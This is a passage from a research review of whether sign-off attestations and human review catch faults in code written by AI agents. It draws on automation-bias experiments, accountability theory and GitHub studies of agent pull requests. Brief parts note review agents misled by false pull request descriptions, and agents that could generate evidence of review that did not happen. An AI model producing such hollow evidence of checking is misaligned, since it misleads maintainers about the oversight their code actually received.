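| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Neither the on-screen prompt nor simply ordering crews to verify had a significant effect. With about 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the order. The first two groups differed by about half an error, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference. The explanation cut commission errors by a third compared with ordinary training, but none of the interventions significantly reduced omission errors.

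Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training reduced one type of error in Skitka's third group, but these students still followed more than two of the six directives they had the means to reject. A project might apply this finding by describing typical agent mistakes on its pull request form, such as tests that never run the new code, instead of repeating that contributors must review.

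The results for paired crews are relevant to independent code review. Skitka made both members of a crew responsible for monitoring, and gave the co-pilot multiplication problems as a modest extra workload. Across the whole experiment, crews followed 54% of the wrong directives. If two people each failed at that rate independently, both would fail only 29% of the time. But pairs did no better than people working alone. They shared a screen and an automated aid, and each could leave the checking to the other. A code reviewer works later and separately, which should help, but the reviewer is no longer independent if they rely on the submitter's signature or on the same AI model that wrote the code.

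### Does being answerable help?

In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. Finding out whether responsibility has any effect requires an experiment that assigns it to participants.

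Skitka and her collaborators studied the effect of accountability on automation bias in several studies. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, used a simulated cockpit and two different populations. People who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) compared forms of accountability and found fewer errors among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In both studies, participants answered for a result that they knew the experimenters were measuring.

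*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from an experiment with 52 students. The students told friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. The study is small, and even its better aid was wrong 20% of the time, far more often than the aids in Skitka's experiments, so checking was more likely to catch an error.

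Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. They varied how accountable the pilots were, which had no significant effect on performance. Looking at the results afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because a careful person may do both.

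The results may conflict because professional pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter's instructions added little. If so, an attestation might affect a newcomer with no reputation at stake more than an established kernel developer. The study of professional pilots may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Nobody has settled this for programmers, and student volunteers in a flight simulation are an imperfect proxy for newcomers who want a patch merged.

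The effort of checking described earlier helps explain why the type of accountability matters. A contributor who sends one patch and never returns loses almost nothing if it fails, so *L* is close to zero. An attestation can add a penalty *P*, which the contributor faces with probability *a* if a fault gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if *qdaP* > *c*. Suppose one patch in ten is faulty and, as before, a half-hour check finds half of the faults. If contributors are penalized for one missed fault in fifty, the penalty must be as bad as losing 500 hours of work before checking is worthwhile. If agents improve until only one patch in fifty is faulty, the required penalty rises to 2,500 hours. In this simple model, a signature that nobody follows up changes nothing, and a fixed penalty leads to less checking as agents improve. Conscience and reputation may make real people more careful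 than the model predicts.

### When accountability improves judgement

Research on accountability extends well beyond automation. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the impact of accountability on a wide range of social judgements and choices. Its question of whether accountability changes "how people think or merely what people say they think" applies directly to attestations. A later chapter, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003), sets out a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

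In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the form that does is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People must know, before they decide, that they will have to answer for the decision. They must respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review adds that the audience should be reasonably well informed, and should care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement.

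Each condition removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. People who know what the audience thinks can adopt its position without weighing the evidence. People who learn that they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. When people can do neither, their best preparation is to anticipate a range of objections, which requires looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning.

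A line signed at the end of the work meets few of these conditions:

| Condition | A line signed at the end | Questions announced in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows before deciding | Only if they know the rule when they start | Yes |
| The audience's views are unknown | Partly; contributors know that maintainers like passing tests and tidy descriptions | Largely, if the questions vary |
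| The person respects the audience | Depends on the project | Depends on the project |
| No pressure to defend earlier choices | The patch is already finished | Better, if people can withdraw or revise without penalty |
| The audience examines how they decided | Rarely | Yes |

Contributors learn of the sign-off rule at different times. A regular Linux contributor knows before starting that the patch will need a sign-off. A newcomer may first learn of the rule from a checkbox on the pull request page, after an agent has written the code and a confident summary of it. By then the newcomer has probably decided that the patch is good. A project could improve the timing simply by putting the rule, and the questions that maintainers are likely to ask, in the instructions for starting work.

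The audience is harder to supply. LLVM's requirement that contributors be able to answer questions is much closer to Tetlock's conditions than a signature alone, provided that contributors expect to be asked. Maintainers could question one contributor in five, chosen at random, which would give every contributor a reason to prepare and take a fifth of the work of questioning everyone.

The statement "I take full responsibility" makes the signer accountable for the outcome, whereas "I reviewed this code" concerns the process, which only the signer witnessed. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of holding people accountable for process, then identifies blind spots in that research. One difficulty in software is that if maintainers reward evidence of a procedure, contributors can have an agent produce that evidence.

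Programming once had a demanding form of process accountability. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through written checklists, the team recorded each defect, and no work passed until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. This result can't be attributed to accountability alone, because inspections also provided trained people and time set aside for reading. Lawrence Votta later found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone before the meeting. The meeting may still have motivated them to prepare, and telling contributors in advance to expect a question could have roughly the same effect today.

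### Labels on AI-written code

The early experiments on programmers studied writing code with AI, using tools much weaker than today's. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the overconfidence is still relevant to attestations because these participants could have signed for insecure code in good faith.

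Telling reviewers that code came from an AI system might make them more careful. In an early eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues (2024), programmers checked and repaired code from a language model. When the code was not labelled, participants often failed to recognise its source. Those who knew the source performed better and searched more, but had a higher mental workload.

In Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, participants spent longer reading labelled code but showed little sign of inspecting it more closely. Together, the two studies give reasonable evidence that a label changes how long people look at code, but only weak evidence that it helps them find more defects. Even a large effect would support disclosure, not attestation. A label is a warning that the code may need checking, whereas a signature is a claim that someone has already checked it, so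 the two could have opposite effects on the reviewer's effort.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They said their willingness to review depended on factors such as a limited scope, evidence of testing beyond the automated checks, and a responsive contributor. Respondents said what they would do in hypothetical scenarios, so the survey cannot show whether an ownership statement would change how many faults the same reviewer finds.

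### Reviews written by AI

Many reviewers now start from AI-written comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a controlled study of expert developers who reviewed code this way. The AI reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more low-severity issues, but not more high-severity ones. The developers saved no time and felt no more confident. Kamalı and colleagues cite the same result as a sign that automated support can draw attention toward easier problems.

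A maintainer who counted comments would conclude that these reviews had become more thorough. A signed statement of review would have been equally true with or without the AI comments. The experiment shows that visible review activity can increase without changing the most important outcome, the detection of severe defects. It does not prove that AI reviews never help with serious problems, because severe defects are usually rarer than minor ones and the experiment therefore had less power to detect a change in how many were found.

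AI reviewers have also improved quickly. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from real bugs. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then asked review agents to examine that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. On open-source code, the best agent in February 2026 identified 47.7% of the bugs in its first five comments, and the best agent in July identified 71.9%. The July agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people had caught only afterwards, which any human review before the merge had missed.

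On two large private repositories, detection was up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of code outside the change. Agents also did worse on large, mixed pull requests and on bugs that required reasoning across distant parts of a program. A human reviewer adds most by looking in those places. If an agent finds 72% of bugs and a person independently finds 40%, together they would find 83%. If the person reviews the change by reading only the lines that the agent flagged, the total stays close to 72%.

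The researchers also found that agents sometimes missed a bug after accepting a misleading pull request description or code comment. Automated reviewers, like human ones, can therefore rely too heavily on the submitter's account of the work. A false statement that someone has tested a change could mislead both.

More checking seems to produce better decisions where researchers have measured it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) found that when people used AI recommendations to shortlist job applicants, how intensively they verified the recommendations influenced the quality of their decisions. It is disputed whether signing an attestation makes people check more. None of these experiments with programmers randomly assigned an attestation to people reviewing AI-written code, and there may be no published experiment that did.

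### A design for the missing experiment

An experiment could recruit programmers to act as submitters. Each would receive a series of agent-written patches for a project they had time to learn, and decide whether to submit, repair or withhold each one. They would earn money for every patch that the project accepted, since contributors in real life also have a reason to submit. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

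| Group | What they learn before starting | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about a statement | They submit or withhold the patch |
| 2 | Nothing about a statement | They must sign that they reviewed the patch, and may go back to it first |
| 3 | They will have to sign | They sign |
| 4 | They will have to sign, and may have to explain their review to an engineer they have not met | They sign, and one in five explains |

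Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of a signature requested after the work is done. Comparing groups 2 and 3 shows the effect of knowing about the signature beforehand, and comparing groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of expecting questions. Researchers who compared only groups 1 and 4 might find a large effect and wrongly attribute it to the signature.

The defects should be realistic and rare. Researchers could find realistic ones by applying Yang and colleagues' method, which traces known bugs to the changes that introduced them, to agent-written pull requests. When the team checked a random sample of 40 bugs from their process, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected from the available context. Most patches in the series should be sound, and the first several should all be sound, as in the mammogram experiment. If every second patch contained a defect, participants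 would soon learn to distrust the agent and check more than they do at work.

The experiment must count false alarms as well as detected faults, because signing might just make people suspicious of everything. False alarms are sound patches that people withhold or wrongly report as faulty. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, measures how well people tell faulty work from sound work as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). Here *H* is the share of faulty patches that people flag, *F* is the share of sound patches that they flag, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose people without an attestation flag 40% of faulty patches and 10% of sound ones, while signers flag 60% and 22%. In both cases, *d′* is about 1.03. The signers catch more faults only because they flag more patches, so a maintainer also loses more good contributions.

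The researchers should track every patch they hand out, including those that nobody submits, to tell deterrence from better checking. Screen recordings and a short written reason for each decision would help show whether a participant withheld a patch after finding a fault in it or withheld it unread to avoid signing.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the eye-tracking studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fault detection from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 384 independent judgements of faulty patches in each group. If each participant judges four patches, and judgements by the same person are moderately correlated (0.2), each group needs about 154 people, or 616 in all. A study with 16 people per group could reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more, so a maintainer could conclude very little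 from a null result.

A second stage would test how signatures affect independent reviewers. The researchers would take patches that submitters had signed in the first stage, without fixing their faults, and give them to new participants to review. Only half of the reviewers would see the signatures, all of which would be genuine. Because both halves would review the same code, any difference in the faults they found would come from seeing the signature. If the reviewers who saw it found fewer faults, that would mean they had relaxed, and the project would have to weigh the faults they missed against any extra faults that submitters caught because they had to sign.

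Paid volunteers know that someone is studying them, which is itself a kind of accountability and could shrink the difference between the groups. A project with many contributors could avoid this by randomly varying its own pull request form, though it would have to wait for real defects to surface. It could also run the trial for months, long enough to observe habituation, where reviewers scrutinize work less as they see more of the same kind. A session of an hour or two would probably miss this effect.

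## Records of who reviews AI-written code

Public repositories hold months of real code reviews, more than a laboratory study could collect. GitHub records who opened, commented on, approved and merged each pull request, so researchers can count how often someone other than the submitter took part. They can't see what that person read, and their counts depend heavily on which repositories they compare and whom they treat as the author.

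The studies in this section show how much visible checking AI-written code gets and who does it. They don't sort projects by whether they require an attestation, so they can't show what effect an attestation has.

### Review rates in different repositories

Many of these studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually work with a subset from repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, which covers January to July 2025. The figures therefore describe how people treated agents much weaker than today's.

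Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from this subset and found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. They then compared agent and human pull requests in the repositories for which they had both:

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed by AI only | Reviewed by people only | Reviewed by both |
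|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 58.8% | 10.1% | 31.1% |
| Agent, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 34.3% |
| Human, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 52.9% | 25.2% | 21.9% |

The last three columns are shares of the pull requests that had a review.

In the shared repositories, agent pull requests went without review slightly less often than human ones. The unreviewed share is higher for agents (61.4%) than for humans (34.5%) because most of the agent pull requests come from other repositories, where 17,840 of 23,980 (74%) had no recorded review. The same-repository comparison is a fairer test of whether projects neglect agents' work, although it doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

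Duma and colleagues count comments by AI reviewers as review, so the higher review rate for agent pull requests did not mean more human review. In the shared repositories, 41% of all agent pull requests and 35% of human ones received comments only from AI reviewers, which accounts for the entire difference in review rates. At least one person took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones.

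On agent pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing style check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Someone giving an instruction may have read the code carefully and noticed a problem, or may just be passing on an error message. The remaining comments include "LGTM" (looks good to me) and "thanks", which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from substantive feedback.

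### Fewer unreviewed merges since 2025

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled 3,000 public repositories that had at least ten stars and pull requests by both agents and people. They retrieved the histories of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. Unlike Duma and colleagues, they measured review only on merged pull requests, and they did not count AI comments as review.

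In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. Merge times for human pull requests also rose, from about five hours to eight.

Projects also seem to have skipped review selectively. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. This could be a sensible use of limited attention, since a bad test usually does less immediate harm than a bad fix, but a test that checks nothing can let later faults through.

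Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if its author was the only person in the discussion, so the fall in unreviewed merges does not mean that independent reviewers took on all this work. The share of agent pull requests with no review fell much more than the share of reviewed agent pull requests that involved only the author. Most of the improvement therefore came from more pull requests having at least one person in the discussion, not from more people joining it.

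The measured share also depends on the averaging method. The 12% figure pools all merged agent pull requests in one month, so busy repositories dominate it. When Agarwal and colleagues gave each project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones had no human review. A small snapshot by Amplifying from July and August 2026, which used a different definition, found that 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer.

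### Whether the person who ran the agent is a reviewer

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a bug fix, reads the result, leaves a comment and merges it. If the agent is the author, a second party has reviewed its work. If the agent is only a tool, the developer has reviewed their own. Agarwal and colleagues' data lead to opposite conclusions depending on which of these descriptions a researcher adopts:

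| People in the discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author took part in 48.0% of human pull requests (18.7% plus 29.3%). The figure for agent pull requests is 65.5%, higher than the human rate, if the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If that person counts as the author, it is 25.4%, about half the human rate. Agarwal and colleagues also found a larger share of author-only discussions for agents when they compared agent and human pull requests within each of 1,553 projects, so differences between projects do not fully explain it.

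Both descriptions are partly right. The person who invoked the agent did not write the code, so they may notice mistakes that a human author would overlook in their own work. But they also chose the task, probably want the change merged, and may already have accepted the agent's explanation of it.

The person who invokes the agent is usually the submitter, who signs the attestation. In the 40.1% of cases where nobody else joined the discussion, that signature would certify the only visible human check. A project that counted submitters as reviewers could therefore report better oversight even when no second person had looked at the code.

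The submitter's own check also matters more when an agent wrote the code. When a project merges a human-written change without review, at least one person has still thought through the code, because they had to in order to write it. Possibly nobody has done so for an agent-written change, and an attestation is meant to ensure that the submitter does.

### How accounts affect the record

Whether GitHub lists the developer as author or reviewer often depends on the agent's design. Farrag (2026) explains in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Claude Code, Codex and most Cursor pull requests come from the developer's account. GitHub therefore records a developer's comment on a Copilot pull request as coming from someone other than the author, but treats a comment on a Codex pull request as the author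 commenting on their own work, even if the developer read both changes equally closely.

Researchers can try to identify the person behind a bot account, but the clues are imperfect. Farrag looked for people assigned to the pull request, people named in a "Requested by" line, and people who requested a review or were asked for one. This broad rule also includes ordinary reviewers. A narrower rule that used only the assignees and the "Requested by" line excluded 29% of the comments that the broad rule had attributed to the person behind the agent.

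Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account had submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. They warn that letting an agent merge its own work may limit independent oversight. However, about 65% of the agent pull requests in their sample came from Codex, which works through the developer's account, so many were probably merged by the developers who had asked Codex to write the code. Those developers were still approving their own submissions, but they could have signed an attestation.

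A bot account can lead to more independent approval among merged changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software faster, compared agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with human ones in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Without approval, they merged only 12% of the agent pull requests but 61% of the human ones. In 88% of those unapproved human merges, the author merged the change.

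The contrast was largest at Airbyte, a project for moving data between systems:

| Airbyte pull requests | Number | Approved by someone else | Merged without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 169 | 72 | 8 of 97 |
| Human | 162 | 17 | 136 of 145 by the author |

Airbyte's agent pull requests were four times as likely as its human ones to get an independent approval, because human contributors rarely waited for one. Even so, the project merged far more of the human changes. If Airbyte's developers had submitted code by Devin, an AI coding agent, from their own accounts, they could presumably have merged it themselves too. At crewAI, a framework for building agents, a change submitted under a human author's name was merged, but a bot account's change deleting the same code stalled without approval.

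The developer's account can also hide earlier work. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer's feedback led to revisions or that a reviewer changed the code. They found such involvement in 15.4%, and the other 5.5% were unclear.

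Reviewers shaped 54 of 156 merged pull requests (35%) by Copilot and Devin, which submit from bot accounts, but only 2 of 208 (1%) by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Developers who use the latter three may ask for corrections before they open the pull request, or may accept the first result without reading it, and neither leaves a public trace. The tools also appear in different kinds of repositories, so the type of account may not explain the whole gap. A pull request with no visible corrections is poor evidence of whether the submitter checked the code, because the checking that an attestation describes mostly takes place before they open it.

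### Whether reviewers become less careful

Experiments on automation complacency suggest that people monitor a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar pattern in AIDev. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests and together submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They divided each person's reviews into ten groups, or deciles, from earliest to latest.

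| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best.

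The change is smaller when measured from the first half of each person's reviews to the second, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The shift across the group is real, but it does not reliably predict how any one reviewer will behave.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. This is plausible, but GitHub records only the total time, so the increase could equally include longer reading.

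The main rival explanation is that agents improved. All four of the agents with enough repeat reviewers to compare received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues ran several checks, which rule out some alternatives but not this one:

- The median size of agent pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not simply receiving smaller changes. Changes of the same size can still contain fewer faults.
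- Approval rates for human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while those for agents rose. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about everything, but better agents would produce the same divergence.
- Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin. This could reflect a change in the reviewers, or similar progress by all three agents.
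- In a statistical model with both experience and date, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with date. But a person's later reviews always come on later dates, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model had little basis for separating the two.

Yu and colleagues put most weight on the fall in comments, from an average of 1.01 to 0.79. They argue that if reviewers had only learned to trust agents more, they would have approved more often but inspected the code just as thoroughly. However, reviewers who were just as thorough could also have left fewer comments because the code had fewer problems. Suppose early pull requests contain two problems each and reviewers comment on half of them, for an average of 1.0 comment. The average falls to 0.8 if later pull requests contain an average of 1.6 problems and reviewers still catch half, or if they still contain two problems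 and reviewers catch only 40%.

Two of the same researchers published a follow-up on the same reviews in September 2026. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) expected the language of the comments to become less informative as reviewers grew used to agents, and to do so before approvals rose. They measured vocabulary range, how unpredictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something or suggested an action. None of the four measures declined significantly across 10,104 comments. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first decile and 17.5 in the last.

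Changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, which is the reverse of the predicted order. There were only weak signs of the predicted order. A more sensitive method, which represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, did show that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would predict, but different people's comments changed in different directions. Some of this change could reflect differences in the code being reviewed.

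The follow-up weakens the case for habituation but does not refute it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as long and specific as before. This pattern fits careful reviewers who found fewer faults, but it also fits inattentive reviewers who still explained the faults they happened to notice. Yu, Liu and Zhang say that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test, but AIDev does not include them.

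Other records point toward more scrutiny of AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could result from more careful reviewing or from worse code. The decline in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found also does not rule out habituation, because more pull requests can get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

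### Merge outcomes by type of reviewer

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared the outcomes of agent pull requests that had different kinds of reviewers. They started with 3,109 pull requests that had inline comments and focused on the 2,456 whose reviewers commented without formally approving the change or requesting revisions.

| Who commented | Number | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
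|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Both, mostly AI | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Both equally | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Both, mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that human involvement substantially improves the outcome, but the figures can't establish this because people choose which pull requests to spend time on. A maintainer's interest in a feature can lead them both to comment on it and to merge it later, while an unwanted change may collect only automated comments until someone closes it.

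The researchers also suggest that poor AI feedback contributes to failure. For the 98 pull requests that had only AI reviewers and closed without merging, they searched the comments for terms related to serious problems such as crashes, security holes and poor design. In 60.2% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments concerned such problems. But without the same measurement for merged pull requests, this doesn't show that poor feedback caused the others to fail.

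A high merge rate does not show that review was good, since a reviewer who catches serious faults may have a lower rate than one who approves everything. Projects also merged 127 pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, which is more relevant to attestations. A person or an automated process decided to merge them, but the comments contain no human assessment of the code.

The number of comments is also hard to interpret. In Yoshioka and colleagues' statistical model, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent ones. The researchers suggest that a long discussion of an agent's work may reflect how much correction the work needs. A project that treated comments as a sign of diligence could therefore reward submitters for sending changes that needed more work.

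### Telemetry from inside companies

Review could be very different in private repositories, where employees have managers and usually expect to maintain what they merge. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* analyses two years of automatically collected data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, and the average pull request was 51.3% larger, which would make a careful review take longer.

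The 31.3% is a relative increase. If a team had merged 10% of its pull requests without review, a 31.3% increase in that share would bring it to 13.1%. If the figure instead refers to the number of unreviewed merges, part of the increase comes from higher output, because developers also merged 16.2% more pull requests overall. The share merged without review would then have risen by only about 13%.

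Faros also has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its product as a platform for observing, optimising and governing AI coding, and companies worried about unreviewed code are likely customers. The report includes only measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which makes large changes more likely to appear in it. The quarters when a team used AI most may also differ from those when it used AI least in other ways, such as staffing or deadlines. The finding is reasonable evidence that unreviewed merges became more common in these companies, but weaker evidence that AI caused the increase.

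In the same data, agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the companies' pull requests, although 60% of developers used an AI tool every week. Most AI-written code in these companies was therefore submitted for review under a person's name, often with nothing to mark it as AI-written. Studies that identify agents by their accounts and other markers miss such code or count it as human. If the same happens in public repositories, the "human" groups in AIDev and in Agarwal and colleagues' sample contain some AI-written code, which would make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

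Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Qodo, a company that sells AI code review, that describes even less human involvement. Qodo says that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is switched on. It presents this as evidence that its kind of product works, while Faros treats missing review as a danger. Neither company's figure shows how many people read the code without commenting.

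### What a silent approval can mean

Someone who approves a pull request without commenting may have read the code carefully or not at all. Duma and colleagues classify both cases as unreviewed because they could not tell them apart. In their shared repositories, people commented on 30.1% of agent pull requests. The share that a person examined could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%, and the range for human pull requests is almost the same. Even 30% may be too high, since it includes pull requests on which people wrote only "thanks".

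When a project rejects a change without explanation, it is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the code. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests and could find no reason for the rejection in 33.1% of them. Some maintainers may have read the code and disliked it, while others may have closed the pull request without reading it, as many of the policies against low-quality AI submissions allow.

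Requiring reviewers to write something would not solve the problem, because agents can write reviews. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight related pull requests in ten minutes on 14 October 2026, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Manji reports that agents draft such reviews there, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the engineer checked the agents' findings thoroughly before the first approval or hardly at all.

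Repeated approvals are also ambiguous. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, and at Bashi AI this happened to a quarter of pull requests in the last few weeks of Manji's study. Sometimes the only change was an update from the main branch, which didn't alter the proposed lines. The engineer described the effort of approving such a pull request again as "close to zero". That is reasonable if the first review was careful, but the second approval looks the same on GitHub whether the first one followed an hour of reading or none.

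## Whether behaviour changed after a rule was adopted

Developers declared AI use much more often in 2026 than in 2025. Rules probably explain some of the rise, but much of it comes from coding tools that add the declaration automatically. Reviewers may also discuss declared AI work more, though the evidence for this is weaker. Neither change shows that submitters check their code more carefully, which is what an attestation is meant to achieve.

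### Projects that adopted a policy

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied the adoption of AI policies on GitHub in *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (2026). According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, adoption was associated with more disclosure of AI use, richer review interaction and "differences in code-quality outcomes".

The rise in disclosure is the easiest of these results to attribute to the policies, because about half of all policies ask for it directly. Richer interaction could mean that reviewers asked more questions, submitters gave fuller answers, or automated reviewers posted more comments. The reported "differences" in quality could be improvements or declines.

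Even a clear rise or fall in a measure can be hard to interpret. One common measure is code churn, roughly the share of new code that developers soon change again or remove. In a widely read 2024 report, the analytics company GitClear treated rising churn after the arrival of AI tools as a sign of falling quality, whereas *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found mixed patterns in projects that had adopted the tools. Churn rises when careless submitters leave mistakes for others to fix, but also when people go back over their own code and correct it, so an attestation that worked could raise or lower churn.

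The effect of a responsibility clause is also difficult to separate from that of a disclosure clause, because policies often contain both. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues collected, 137 require disclosure, and at least 45 of those also require a high level of human involvement. If quality improved in those projects, the average improvement would not show which clause helped. Projects that add one clause at a time would allow a cleaner comparison, but Hora and colleagues found few revisions that dealt with accountability.

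Most of these policies also date from 2026, so by August researchers could have followed them for eight months at most. That is long enough to count declarations and comments, but many defects take longer to surface.

### How a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that protecting scarce maintainer attention is one of the main reasons projects give in their policies. A project is therefore most likely to write a policy when careless submissions are at their worst, and submissions may improve over the next few months even if the policy has no effect.

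Suppose a project usually gets ten careless submissions a month, then gets thirty in one month and adopts an attestation in response. The next month it gets twelve. That is a 60% fall, but twelve is still slightly above normal, and the attestation may have had no effect, because an unusually high count tends to be followed by a more typical one (regression to the mean).

A long-term trend can create the opposite error. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. They fitted a statistical model to the years before 2025, used it to project what would have happened without the spread of AI tools, and compared that with what did happen. More pull requests arrived in 2025, and projects merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18%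 below the projection, the same relative drop as from 55% to 45%.

A project that adopted a policy during this decline could see its merge rate fall even if the policy helped. Researchers can allow for the trend by subtracting the change in similar projects that have no policy:

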